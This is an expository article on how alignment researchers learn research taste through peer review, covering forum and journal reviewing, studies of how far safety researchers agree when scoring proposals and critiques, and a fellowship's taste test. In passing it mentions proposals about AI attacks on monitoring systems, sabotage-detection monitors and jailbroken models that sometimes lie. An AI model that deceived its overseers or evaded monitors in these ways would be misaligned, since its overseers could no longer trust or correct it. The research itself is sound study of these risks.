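Shah may be underestimating the value of published reviews to learners. A new fellow can find plenty of finished papers to study but very few examples of an experienced researcher critiquing one. But if he is right about the extra work, far fewer authors would get comments if experts were asked to publish everything they now say privately.

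Seb Farquhar, another alignment researcher, was more optimistic. He thought reviews encourage clearer thinking, catch some errors, help groups use one another's work, and pick out the most important results. In his view, alignment researchers avoided existing journals and conferences because reviews were slow and often careless, and few reviewers knew the field. He also suspected that authors seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use.

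Farquhar had been considering a journal that would pay for thorough reviews and return them within about two weeks. In his ideal version, people would bet on a paper's eventual impact, and the journal would give more weight to reviewers whose bets had made money. Reviewers would learn how well they judge importance, but only after years, and someone would still have to decide how to measure impact.

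### Reviewing with hindsight

The call for alignment reviews was part of LessWrong's annual review, in which users nominate posts that are at least a year old and cast preliminary votes, then write reviews, and then hold a final vote on which posts have lasting value. Posts need at least one review to reach the final vote. For 2021, users nominated 88 alignment posts.

The delay helps reviewers judge importance, because they can see whether other researchers used the idea. An organiser suggested that reviewers check the details soon after publication, when the author can still fix mistakes, and leave the larger assessment until a couple of years later.

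Shimi's own reviews show that a post can be important even if some of its assumptions are wrong. He reviewed a post by Andrew Critch about disasters that could arise from many companies and AI systems interacting, without any single AI taking over. Shimi found some of the assumptions unconvincing, such as the idea that companies always make the most efficient change available. He still considered it one of the most important posts ever written on AI risk scenarios, and he had asked everyone he mentored in alignment to study it.

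Authors can also review their own work, as Segerie did when he revisited his critique of interpretability. He could compare what he had expected with what happened, which is feedback on taste that researchers rarely get. He is now more optimistic, but mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which disappointed Google DeepMind, so his new view needs checking too.

Kokotajlo's post went through this process after Shimi and colleagues reviewed it, and it drew an unusual number of reviews. One reviewer praised the question but thought the examples sounded impressive without explaining what the systems would accomplish. He would have replaced them with a single sentence. Kokotajlo was sad to learn that the post seemed meant to impress people with how big a trillion is. He saw a trillion as just a number and had written the examples to give it some content.

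He also explained that he had spent a few months changing the settings in the spreadsheet version of Cotra's model to find out which of his disagreements with Cotra affected the forecast most. It was the one about how much computing power training would require, so he wrote the post about that. If he had said this in the introduction, the 2021 reviewers might have seen why he didn't need to argue that anyone would soon have a trillion times more computing power.

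Even people judging reviews can easily miss a correction in the comments. An organiser who awarded prizes for reviews that year had liked this one for its detailed treatment of the examples. He agreed with Kokotajlo that Shimi and colleagues had described Kokotajlo's argument unfairly, and admitted that, ideally, he would have read more of their exchange before commenting on the review.

Learners could practise predicting the final vote by rating ten new posts when they appear and comparing their ratings with the result a year or two later. But voters may favour well-known authors, so someone who learned to predict the vote perfectly might only have learned whom the community admires. One participant in the discussions worried that a ranking of alignment posts would mostly sort them by prestige.

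### A journal that pays its reviewers

The new Alignment Journal has taken up several of Farquhar's ideas. It began inviting selected papers around September 2026, with eight senior editors and an advisory board that includes Paul Christiano. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that anyone could now submit. The journal's website soon listed a paper under review on how people could safely let some AI agents approve the actions of others. The journal doesn't appear to have published any papers or reviews of its own yet.

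Reviewers for the Alignment Journal judge papers by three criteria:

- Correctness means that the claims deserve belief. Proofs must hold, methods must be rigorous, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.
- Insight means that the paper improves our principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is usually not enough.
- Value means that the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

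The journal's third criterion is unusually demanding because the reviewer has to name a group of readers and compare the paper with whatever else they could be reading. A reviewer who asked only whether a paper could eventually be useful to someone could approve almost any competent paper. Comparing a paper with other reading is fairly close to how a researcher compares possible projects, although the reviewer already knows the results.

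The journal also wants papers whose main claim would still matter if you removed any particular model or dataset. It welcomes counterexamples and impossibility results, but editors will usually reject a benchmark or a test of what a model can do unless it comes with a conceptual advance. The invented MATS plan for measuring how often a monitor catches sabotage probably wouldn't meet this standard, but it could still be a good project, because a company choosing a monitor this year needs to know how well the available ones work. A fellow who relied only on this journal's decisions to learn what matters might undervalue that kind of work.

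Authors must post a preprint, and papers under review appear on the website, where any researcher can volunteer to review them. Editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would any other reviewer's. The editors hope this will attract people who want to read the paper, which is one advantage forums have over conferences.

The Alignment Journal's plan, which it expects to revise, includes a possible pay scale for reviewers. Each would get $100 plus $20 a page, with that sum doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline. Writing the public summary would earn a reviewer $300 more. For a 20-page paper, a standard review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the summary would earn $1,500.

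The bonus for excellence requires somebody to grade the review, which matters for training. None of the forum formats guarantees reviewers an assessment of their work. The grade would be more useful with an explanation, such as "you checked the proofs but missed that the main assumption is unrealistic". Reviewers may also learn to please whoever grades them. The journal is considering letting authors help judge the quality of reviews, and it recognises that reviewers might then believe favourable reviews pay better.

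Reviewers stay anonymous during the confidential discussion. If the journal accepts the paper, it plans to publish their names by default. Reviewers of rejected papers remain anonymous, and the journal acknowledges that a reviewer could therefore unfairly block a good paper without being identified.

### The reviewer's abstract

The journal will publish each accepted paper with two abstracts, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. It now calls the second a review summary. Its organisers dislike that conferences reduce hours of expert reading to a decision to accept or reject. They chose not to publish the whole discussion, though it would preserve more of that work, because they think people argue more honestly in private and readers don't want to follow a long exchange to find out how it ended.

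They first tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Each review was supposed to cover the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work in 150 to 500 words. Reviewers were told to avoid an overall verdict and to describe each deficiency instead of just calling something weak. Authors could ask for changes and, if they couldn't agree with the reviewers and editors, withdraw the paper. The organisers had expected conflict over this but reported very little of it.

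One of the ODYSSEY papers presents a mathematical theory of why larger AI models are more capable. In this theory, a model has a fixed capacity, which it can use for specialised circuits that each help with a single task or for general circuits that help with all of them. According to the abstract, general capabilities emerge abruptly once a model is large enough.

In the reviewer's abstract, Rif Saurous explains that nothing in the theory is learned. The authors calculate the best way to divide a given capacity, and leave out training, the supply of data and the cost of computing. The abrupt change appears when you compare models of different sizes. It doesn't describe what happens to one model during training, although a reader could easily take it to mean that real AI systems will suddenly become general as they train. Saurous also notes that the paper doesn't explain why so many general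 circuits appear at the threshold, and that nobody knows which values of the theory's parameters are realistic.

He never calls the paper good or bad, but a reader can tell what it would be useful for. Other writers found the rule harder to follow. An anonymous reviewer called one result a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known work. Reviewing a decision theory paper by Demski, Daniel Herrmann warned that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, but recommended the paper to people interested in the subject. Both reviewers gave verdicts of a sort, but they explained them well enough for a reader to disagree.

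Anyone can use the published pairs for practice. A learner could read one of the ODYSSEY papers and the authors' abstract, write a reviewer's abstract, and compare it with the real one. Learning that Saurous noticed the missing training process when they didn't is much more specific feedback than a score. With the new journal, learners could do this while a paper is still under review, and also predict whether the editors will accept it. They will get a reviewer's abstract to compare with only if the paper is accepted, so they will learn less about the faults that lead to rejection.

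The journal will let reviewers use AI freely and may give them a report from a specialised AI review service, which costs $30 to $50 a paper. It will probably hold this report back until reviewers have submitted their own, so that they don't all start from the same list of criticisms. This order is also good for learning, because reviewers practise finding objections themselves before they check the AI's report for errors they missed. Reviewers who start by asking an AI for objections get little of that practice.

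### What each format exercises

| Format | Finding errors | Judging importance | Restating the work fairly | Who can correct the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 forum reviews | Yes, mainly gaps in the argument | Yes, in a separate part | Yes, in the opening summary | The author and other readers, in public |
| LessWrong annual review | If the reviewer chooses | Yes, with at least a year's hindsight | If the reviewer chooses | Anyone who comments |
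| Alignment Journal | Yes, including proofs and methods | Yes, under insight and value | Mostly the reviewer who writes the abstract | Authors, editors and other reviewers, in private |

Kokotajlo's case suggests that restating a paper is harder than it may seem. Three careful readers spent much of their review on an assumption he didn't make. Before criticising a paper, a learner could write down its argument, including what the argument does not depend on, and a mentor could have them show this to the author. Authors can check it quickly and are usually the best judges of what they meant.

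Authors are not the best judges of whether their work matters. The annual review has an advantage in judging this because it happens later, when there is more evidence. It is also the easiest format for a beginner to join. But its reviewers can write a paragraph of praise without checking a single step, while a journal reviewer is supposed to check them all. A learner who wants to get better at finding errors would therefore do better to review a new paper for its author, even informally.

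Researchers have studied what people learn from critiquing others' work, but nobody appears to have measured whether any of these formats improves reviewers' judgment. The LessWrong organiser behind the 2023 call said he had got a lot out of reviewing a series of debates about AI risk, including new directions for his own work. The Alignment Journal plans to track how promptly reviewers respond, how far editors agree about the quality of reviews, and how satisfied authors are. These figures could help measure the quality of the reviews, but not whether writing them made anyone a better reviewer.

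With enough volunteers, the journal could test whether reviewing a paper improves a person's later reviews. Whenever two equally qualified people offer to review a paper and the editors need only one, they could choose at random. Some months later, both people could review the same new paper, and editors who didn't know which of them had been chosen before could grade the reviews. To get groups of 60, as in the test suggested for MATS, the journal would have to fill every reviewer's place on about 24 papers this way, at two or three reviewers a paper.

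## How far safety researchers agree about proposals and critiques

The Alignment Journal plans to track how far its editors agree about the quality of reviews. Such figures matter to learners too, because if two experienced researchers would give a proposal opposite verdicts, a fellow who hears only one of them may pick up that person's habits and mistake them for taste. Researchers have measured agreement among judges of safety proposals and among judges of critiques, and in both cases recorded what happened when the judges talked to one another.

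### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues tested how well AI models judge safety research by comparing the models' judgments with those of ten researchers. They recruited the ten, who had between six months and four years of experience, through MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions that a safety researcher might ask. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's testers hadn't thought of. One proposal was to measure whether an AI attacks more successfully after seeing records of its earlier dealings with the monitor.

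Each proposal was about 280 words long. The researchers scored it from 1 to 5, imagining that they were mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where researchers pitch ideas and fellows choose among them. A 1 meant the idea might have come from a typical AI model, a 3 from a fellow talking over lunch, and a 5 from an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

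Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Partners might agree out of politeness, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the conversation. A researcher who gives proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2 agrees with anyone in the other pair who also scores A above B. Ties don't count, so people who chose at random would agree half the time.

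### Agreement before and after discussion

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with people in the other pair 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments they held with strong confidence. The table gives the full results, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
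| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The rise in agreement from 53% to 68% combines two changes, because the first figure covers all judgments before discussion and the second covers only the confident ones after it. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion.

In a like-for-like comparison of strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. With samples this small, the nine-point difference could easily be luck. If the 58 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around the 68% would run from about 55% to 79%, but it should be wider because many comparisons involve the same people and proposals.

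Strong-confidence judgments matched about 41 times out of 70 before discussion and about 40 times out of 58 afterwards, so the number of matches barely changed while clashes fell by about ten. Discussion may have made some researchers less confident in judgments they couldn't defend to a partner. That would make the remaining confident judgments more reliable without improving anyone's judgment overall. It would still be useful, because a researcher who knows which of their opinions are shaky can run a quick experiment before relying on them.

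Discussion looks more useful when the scores differ widely. When a confident researcher scored two proposals for different questions at least two points apart, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% after. For proposals that answered the same question, it rose from 46% to 83%, although these figures come from only 26 and 18 comparisons. Discussion combined with strict filtering probably identifies proposals that are clearly better or worse, but most judgments don't pass the filter. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, only 65 of them with strong confidence.

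### One researcher's share of the results

One of the ten researchers supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons. This person agreed with the other pair 59% of the time when working alone, and 62% of the time on strong-confidence judgments after discussion. The six other researchers with such judgments agreed 75% of the time overall, but on only 28 comparisons. Seven of those came from one person, whose judgments all matched.

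Baig and colleagues point out that agreement rose for all seven researchers, which is encouraging, but four of the seven had four comparisons or fewer. The starting figures also include every judgment the researchers made alone, at any level of confidence, so the rise again combines the effects of discussion and of leaving out doubtful judgments.

Baig and colleagues used the scores to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a confident preference of at least two points. Researchers from the other pair agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The researcher who supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons also set the preferred answer in 38 of the 92 pairs. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them the estimate falls to about 70%. A stricter check that uses only people who scored both proposals gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

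The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with the estimated 77% for people. The comparison somewhat favours the people because they had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models judged alone.

Baig and colleagues also collected judgments on another 24 questions, using only four of the researchers and a slightly different way of generating proposals. Agreement was much lower, and they concluded that these data were of lower quality. They may be right, but without a separate measure of quality, the low agreement could equally mean that the proposals were harder to tell apart.

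### Discussion, averaging and more time

Averaging two people's opinions takes much less effort than having them talk. To test it, Baig and colleagues took the strong-confidence preferences from before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging and 68% after discussion. They took this as a sign that discussion adds information missing from the individual scores.

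That conclusion is plausible, but averaging could hardly have done much better. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that any two researchers' scores have a correlation of r. The two will then agree on which of two randomly chosen proposals is better with a probability of ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so agreement of 59% implies a correlation of about 0.28. The average of two such researchers' scores would have a correlation of r√(2/(1 + r)) with a third researcher's, or about 0.35, which implies agreement of 61%. The 44 comparisons that remained after averaging are too few to detect a gain of two percentage points, so the test shows only that averaging had no large benefit.

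One reader of the study objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions and another 60 to discuss them, which comes to 10 minutes per proposal. Someone deciding how to spend four months would look up earlier work and perhaps try a small experiment, and 10 minutes is too short for either.

In a separate exercise, researchers compared longer proposals by people and by models without any discussion, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers needed more time. Each kind of proposal won about half the time. This is weak evidence that the models' proposals were as good as the human ones, because the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time. If people choose almost at random, any two kinds of proposal will appear equally good.

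Agreement can be low outside AI safety too. A panel of 105 researchers in *Ideation Arena* (2026) agreed on the overall quality of research ideas in 56.8% of comparisons.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and found 129 disagreements in the transcripts. Fable 5 summarised them, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement a main cause, so the percentages depend on one model's reading. The last column of the table lists possible ways to settle each kind of disagreement.

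| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work in new settings | 23% | An experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about what the programme wants |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A partner who points to the sentence |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | A partner who names the paper |
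| Both found the text confusing | 6% | The proposal's writer |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% | The instructions, which told researchers not to focus on this |
| Other causes | 19% | |

Misreading caused about one disagreement in six, a surprisingly large share for proposals only 280 words long. A mentor who dislikes a proposal could take a minute to check their reading of it with the fellow, who would also learn where the writing is unclear.

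In the paper's example of a disagreement, two researchers ranked proposals about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. One preferred a proposal to check directly whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model's behaviour, because it was the simplest first step and other work could build on it. Her partner thought this merely did what the question asked. He preferred another proposal and mentioned research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. She softened her view and gave both proposals a 3, but she still ranked the simple one slightly higher, and he didn't change his ranking.

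They seem to have differed in which earlier work they knew about, as well as in how much they valued novelty. She said she hadn't personally seen relevant papers on the simple idea, while he knew of research that supported the alternative. If somebody had already checked for such traces, she might have changed her mind without valuing novelty any more than before. Hearing "I'd support this if nobody has done it" would be much more useful to a fellow than hearing only that one mentor liked the idea and another didn't, because the fellow could then search for earlier work.

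Misreadings, gaps in knowledge and confusion about instructions account for 31% of the disagreements, and conversation can quickly settle them. Yet discussion didn't raise the overall agreement rate, which would have gone from 53% to about 68% if all of these disagreements had turned into agreement. One reason may be that two people who have cleared up a misreading can still disagree about the proposal. A pair can also agree on something that the other pair never considered, or follow whichever partner argues more confidently.

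Disagreements about facts are harder to settle by talking, but they can provide better feedback later. Suppose one mentor gives a lie detector a 70% chance of working on unfamiliar topics and another gives it 20%. If they write these numbers down, the experiment's result will support one estimate over the other. No experiment can settle how much a programme should value novelty, so mentors can only explain the weight they give it and show the fellow how the ranking changes with different weights.

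Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies give researchers proposals from their own narrower areas of expertise, since the ten researchers sometimes judged subjects they didn't specialise in. That would probably reduce gaps in knowledge and perhaps some disagreements about facts. But the specialists might share the same mistaken expectations. Wen's panels of specialists, for instance, picked the better idea only about half the time.

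### What the preferred proposals had in common

Baig and colleagues asked five AI models to compare the proposals in each of the benchmark's 92 pairs on importance (which would matter more for safety if completed), tractability (which a competent team of two was more likely to finish) and novelty (which was newer). Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, and less tractable, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.42. (Baig and colleagues write that the tractability correlation is roughly −0.2, but their chart shows the stronger correlations given here.) The models' ratings of importance were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.23.

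This doesn't mean that safety researchers dislike feasible projects. They were instructed not to worry much if a project was too long, because someone could adjust its scope later. The lowest score on the scale was for a typical idea from an AI model, which encouraged researchers to reward anything unexpected. One researcher also set the preferred answer in 38 of the pairs, so the pattern may partly reflect that person's taste.

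A fellow who practised on these pairs could therefore learn to favour ambitious projects that two people are unlikely to finish, which would be a bad lesson for a first project. If a programme uses scores as feedback, it should tell fellows whether the judges took feasibility into account.

Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial in December 2025. They entered two model-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program without telling the selectors, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last.

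The trial also tested the taste of the people who ran it. One of the three authors had read 40 model-generated proposals and shortlisted three, and the other two authors had picked the final pair from those. So the proposal that came last in the selection had already been chosen twice by people studying research taste. This is an anecdote about only two proposals, but it fits the low agreement in the main study.

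### Scoring a critique

Judges might agree more easily about critiques than about proposals, because they can assess a critique from what is on the page and don't have to guess how a project will turn out. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. On many of these subjects, nobody can check who is right, but Cooper and colleagues argue that people can still judge whether an objection damages a particular argument.

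The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. The product of the two is the share of confidence in the position that a reader who initially found it convincing should lose. Three other scores cover correctness, clarity and "dead weight", meaning material that adds nothing to the argument. The sixth score measures how far the critique sticks to a single issue, which isn't a measure of quality, and the seventh is an overall score that starts from the product of centrality and strength.

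Suppose a reader thinks interpretability could prevent a disaster in two independent ways, by detecting deception or by predicting dangerous abilities, and gives each a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 75%. If a critic completely refutes the argument about deception, that chance falls to 50%, a loss of one third, so the critique's centrality is about 0.33. If the critic only halves the reader's confidence in that argument, the critique's strength is 0.5, and strength times centrality is about 0.17. The reader's estimate should then fall by that fraction, from 75% to 62.5%.

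One of the dataset's examples is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The argument goes like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral obligation to marry Madeline.

One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this a centrality of 1, because the position would fail if a premise were a moral claim. But they gave it strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and you can accept that she believes it and still think she is wrong. The overall scores were 0, 0 and 0.05.

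Another critique makes the same objection to the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to derive. All three raters gave this critique a strength of 1, with overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques say that the argument assumes an "ought" without saying so, and a hurried reader could easily accept either. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the faulty one an overall score of 0.9. The raters reached almost opposite verdicts on the two because they checked whether each objection was true of the premise it targeted. A learner who is told only that "the argument already assumes a moral claim" might not notice the difference.

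### Using the rubric on a research plan

The rubric can also make feedback on a fellow's critique more specific. The table applies it to four invented objections to the plan for measuring how often an AI monitor catches sabotaged code.

| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect result | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
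| With 200 tasks, the experiment can't tell similar monitors apart | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Catching sabotage doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| The plan doesn't justify its theory of impact | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The objection about guarantees is true, but the plan contains no promise of one, so the critic who raised it should reread the plan. The objection about the theory of impact concerns something essential but doesn't identify a doubtful step. That critic should name one, such as the assumption that companies will act on the results, and say why it might fail. If the critics received only an overall score of 0, neither would know what to change.

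Several rules in the rubric address faults that appeared in the public exchanges about alignment research. Cooper and colleagues give little credit to a critic who only says that a claim lacks support, unless the claim is obviously suspect. Ngo made much the same complaint about Segerie's "I don't see how X". A critique that refutes something the author didn't claim can score highly on strength but not on centrality. Shimi and his fellow reviewers made roughly this mistake when they attacked an assumption that Kokotajlo hadn't made. When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so critics have a reason to ask what the author meant.

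Other rules concern what critics can expect an author to know already. A critique loses credit if anyone who held the position would have thought of it, as with "this policy could have downsides", which Cooper and colleagues call "priced in". A critique also scores lower if a minor, obvious change to the argument would answer it. But if the position proposes a method or an experiment, a critique that finds a loophole keeps its high score even when the loophole is easy to close. That suits research proposals, because an easy fix helps only if someone notices that it is needed, as with the objection about false alarms.

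### How far the raters agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and up to five other people also rated some of them. Short positions and critiques took about 5 to 15 minutes each to rate, but *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that some ratings took more than half an hour.

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two people's ratings as a weighted average of the gaps between their scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Two raters who differ by 0.2 on the overall score and by 0.2 on the product of strength and centrality, but agree on everything else, are 0.14 apart. Oesterheld's ratings were on average 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings on the 209 critiques they both rated. For two other raters, the averages were 0.151 and 0.159.

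These distances seem small, but the average overall score was only a little above 0.3, so raters would often have been close just because both recognised a bad critique. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that the long critiques they wrote were almost always strong and had a recognisable style. The rating form didn't normally show where a critique came from, but raters could often guess.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 against the human ratings, which are noisy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this means a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' average overall rating. The square of 0.85 is 0.72, so on this estimate about 28% of the variation in the experts' ratings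 is noise. Two individual raters would then correlate with each other at about 0.7 at most. By the formula for pairs of proposals, the safety researchers' 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09.

Critiques may not be that much easier to judge than proposals. The critiques ranged from worthless to decisive, but the proposals were much more alike because an automated process had already cut 80 drafts for each question down to three. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were either 2 or 3. This restriction of range, which also affects MATS's plan scores, makes any two judges look less consistent. The people who rated the critiques had also developed their rubric together, while the ten safety researchers worked from instructions that somebody else had written.

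Still, part of the difference probably comes from the task. Raters can judge whether Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains a moral claim without predicting how an experiment will turn out. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct, but after discussion they agreed closely on how strong the critique was. Separating these judgments helps reviewers, who will regularly have to assess good arguments for conclusions they reject.

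### What eight hours of discussion changed

To see how discussion would affect ratings, Cooper and colleagues selected 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated some. They then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They had agreed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed.

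The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 at the start and from 0.058 to 0.069 by the end. In the vast majority of large disagreements, all raters ended up within 0.3 of each other.

Raters disagreed most often because they interpreted the text differently or had different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Some large gaps in correctness scores arose because raters had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were wrong, and they usually settled these quickly. Disagreements in the middle of the scale were harder to explain. When one rater gave a strength of 0.4 and another gave 0.6, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference.

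Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critic compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling raters found the comparison.

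The third was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have considered that objection. Mentors face the same problem with a fellow's research plan, but they can ask the fellow which objections they have considered.

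Cooper and colleagues' results look much more favorable to discussion than those of Baig and colleagues, but Cooper and colleagues used a weaker test. They compared the raters with an average from the same discussion, so the raters would have moved closer to it even if they had all converged on a mistake. Baig and colleagues checked each pair against people who had not taken part. A fairer comparison would need a second group to discuss the same 52 critiques separately.

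Cooper and colleagues' data also suggest that people can get much of the benefit of discussion without a meeting. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, and their average distance from the eventual group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, which is most of the way to where the raters ended up. She had AI ratings to compare with, but felt they helped much less than looking again. This is one person's result, and her ratings contributed to the group average. If it holds for others, some of the benefit people credit to discussion may come from rereading the text.

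Baig and colleagues could test this by having half of their researchers spend the 60 minutes rereading the proposals alone. If those researchers agreed with outsiders as often as the ones who talked did, fellowships could have mentors score a plan twice, a few days apart, which is much easier to arrange than a meeting. The conversation might still help the fellow, who could hear why the mentors disagreed.

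Learners can also practise with the critique dataset, which researchers can request for work on AI safety. It includes ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations. A learner could rate a critique, compare the result with the experts' first ratings, and then read which argument changed their minds. The 52 critiques with several raters are the best place to start, because a learner who disagrees with Cooper can check whether the other experts also disagreed with him.

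## Judging research ideas compared with producing them

Learners who compare their ratings with those of experts practise judging other people's work. Fellowships hope that this also helps them come up with good projects of their own. That is likely if judging and producing are mostly the same skill, but less likely if they are separate.

### A taste test for applicants

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a research-taste test in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction called the "nanobot scenario". The test was optional because each stream (one or more mentors with a shared agenda) ran its own selection at the final stage and could decide whether to use it. Of the 791 applicants who reached that stage in the empirical track, 393 took the test. MATS gave each of them a score and either a tier or a flag for misusing AI tools.

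| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12.5%) |

Mentors were about four times as likely to rank an applicant from the top tier as one from the bottom tier. But the scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlapped heavily. According to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the median ranked applicant scored 54.1, and a quarter of the unranked applicants scored above 55.2.

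Streams ranked 26% of the people who took the test and 11% of those who didn't, and the test-takers also had better records on average. The test's AUC of 0.63 compares test-takers only with one another, so these differences don't support MATS's conclusion that the AUC looks too high. A bigger concern is that streams that asked for the test may care more about taste than other streams do, so the test might predict less well for other streams.

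### Taste and track record

MATS also had a score built from each applicant's record, weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. An AI model graded the application materials. Among the test-takers, this score had an AUC of 0.62, almost the same as the taste test's, but the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.03.

Two unrelated scores should work better together than either does alone. If both were independent and followed a bell curve, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.68. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the combination reached 0.67, although the 95% interval for the improvement just includes zero.

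If judging and producing research ideas were one skill, people with better research records should have done better on the taste test. With 393 people, the true correlation between records and test scores is probably between −0.07 and 0.13. Noise in the test can't easily explain such a low correlation, because scores on its two parts correlated at 0.64. Most applicants with weak records had dropped out earlier, and this restriction of range may hide part of the relationship. But even if it had halved the spread of record scores, correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.13 to only about 0.25.

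However, a research record is an imperfect measure of how well someone produces ideas. A PhD student in a large laboratory might have five papers on problems that a supervisor chose, while a self-taught applicant with better ideas has none. The result is therefore stronger evidence that taste differs from having a good CV than that judging ideas is a different skill from producing them.

### Why being ranked is not the same as doing good research

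An applicant counts as ranked if the mentors of at least one stream put them on their list. A test that predicts rankings therefore predicts mentors' judgments of applicants they have not yet worked with, and those judgments also depend on whether the person suits their projects.

The mentors also seem to have known the test results, since MATS reports that streams "looked past the score" when there was evidence of AI misuse. If mentors relied on the scores, the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test, and even a useless test could predict their rankings quite well if they all trusted it.

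MATS's coding test had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the same test predicted who got into three earlier cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. Because applicants with low coding scores rarely got in, the weak relation to ratings probably understates the test's value, but there is no sign that the test picked better researchers.

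The taste test may do better, but MATS had no evaluations of the new fellows to check this against when it analysed its selection process in May 2026. The check will be weak because even if all 103 ranked test-takers joined the programme, MATS would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.28 or higher.

### The applicants who used AI

The 24 flagged applicants scored almost exactly as well as the top tier. By spring 2026, an AI model could apparently help someone write an assessment that graders found as good as those of the best applicants. Some of these people might have done well anyway, and MATS may have noticed only the more polished cases. But nobody can tell from a high score on an unsupervised assessment whether the applicant has good taste or relied on a good AI model.

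MATS probably also failed to catch some people who misused AI. They would mostly have landed in the upper tiers and made those tiers less informative. Putting the 24 known cases in the top tier, where their scores would place them, lowers the AUC of the tiers alone from 0.63 to about 0.60.

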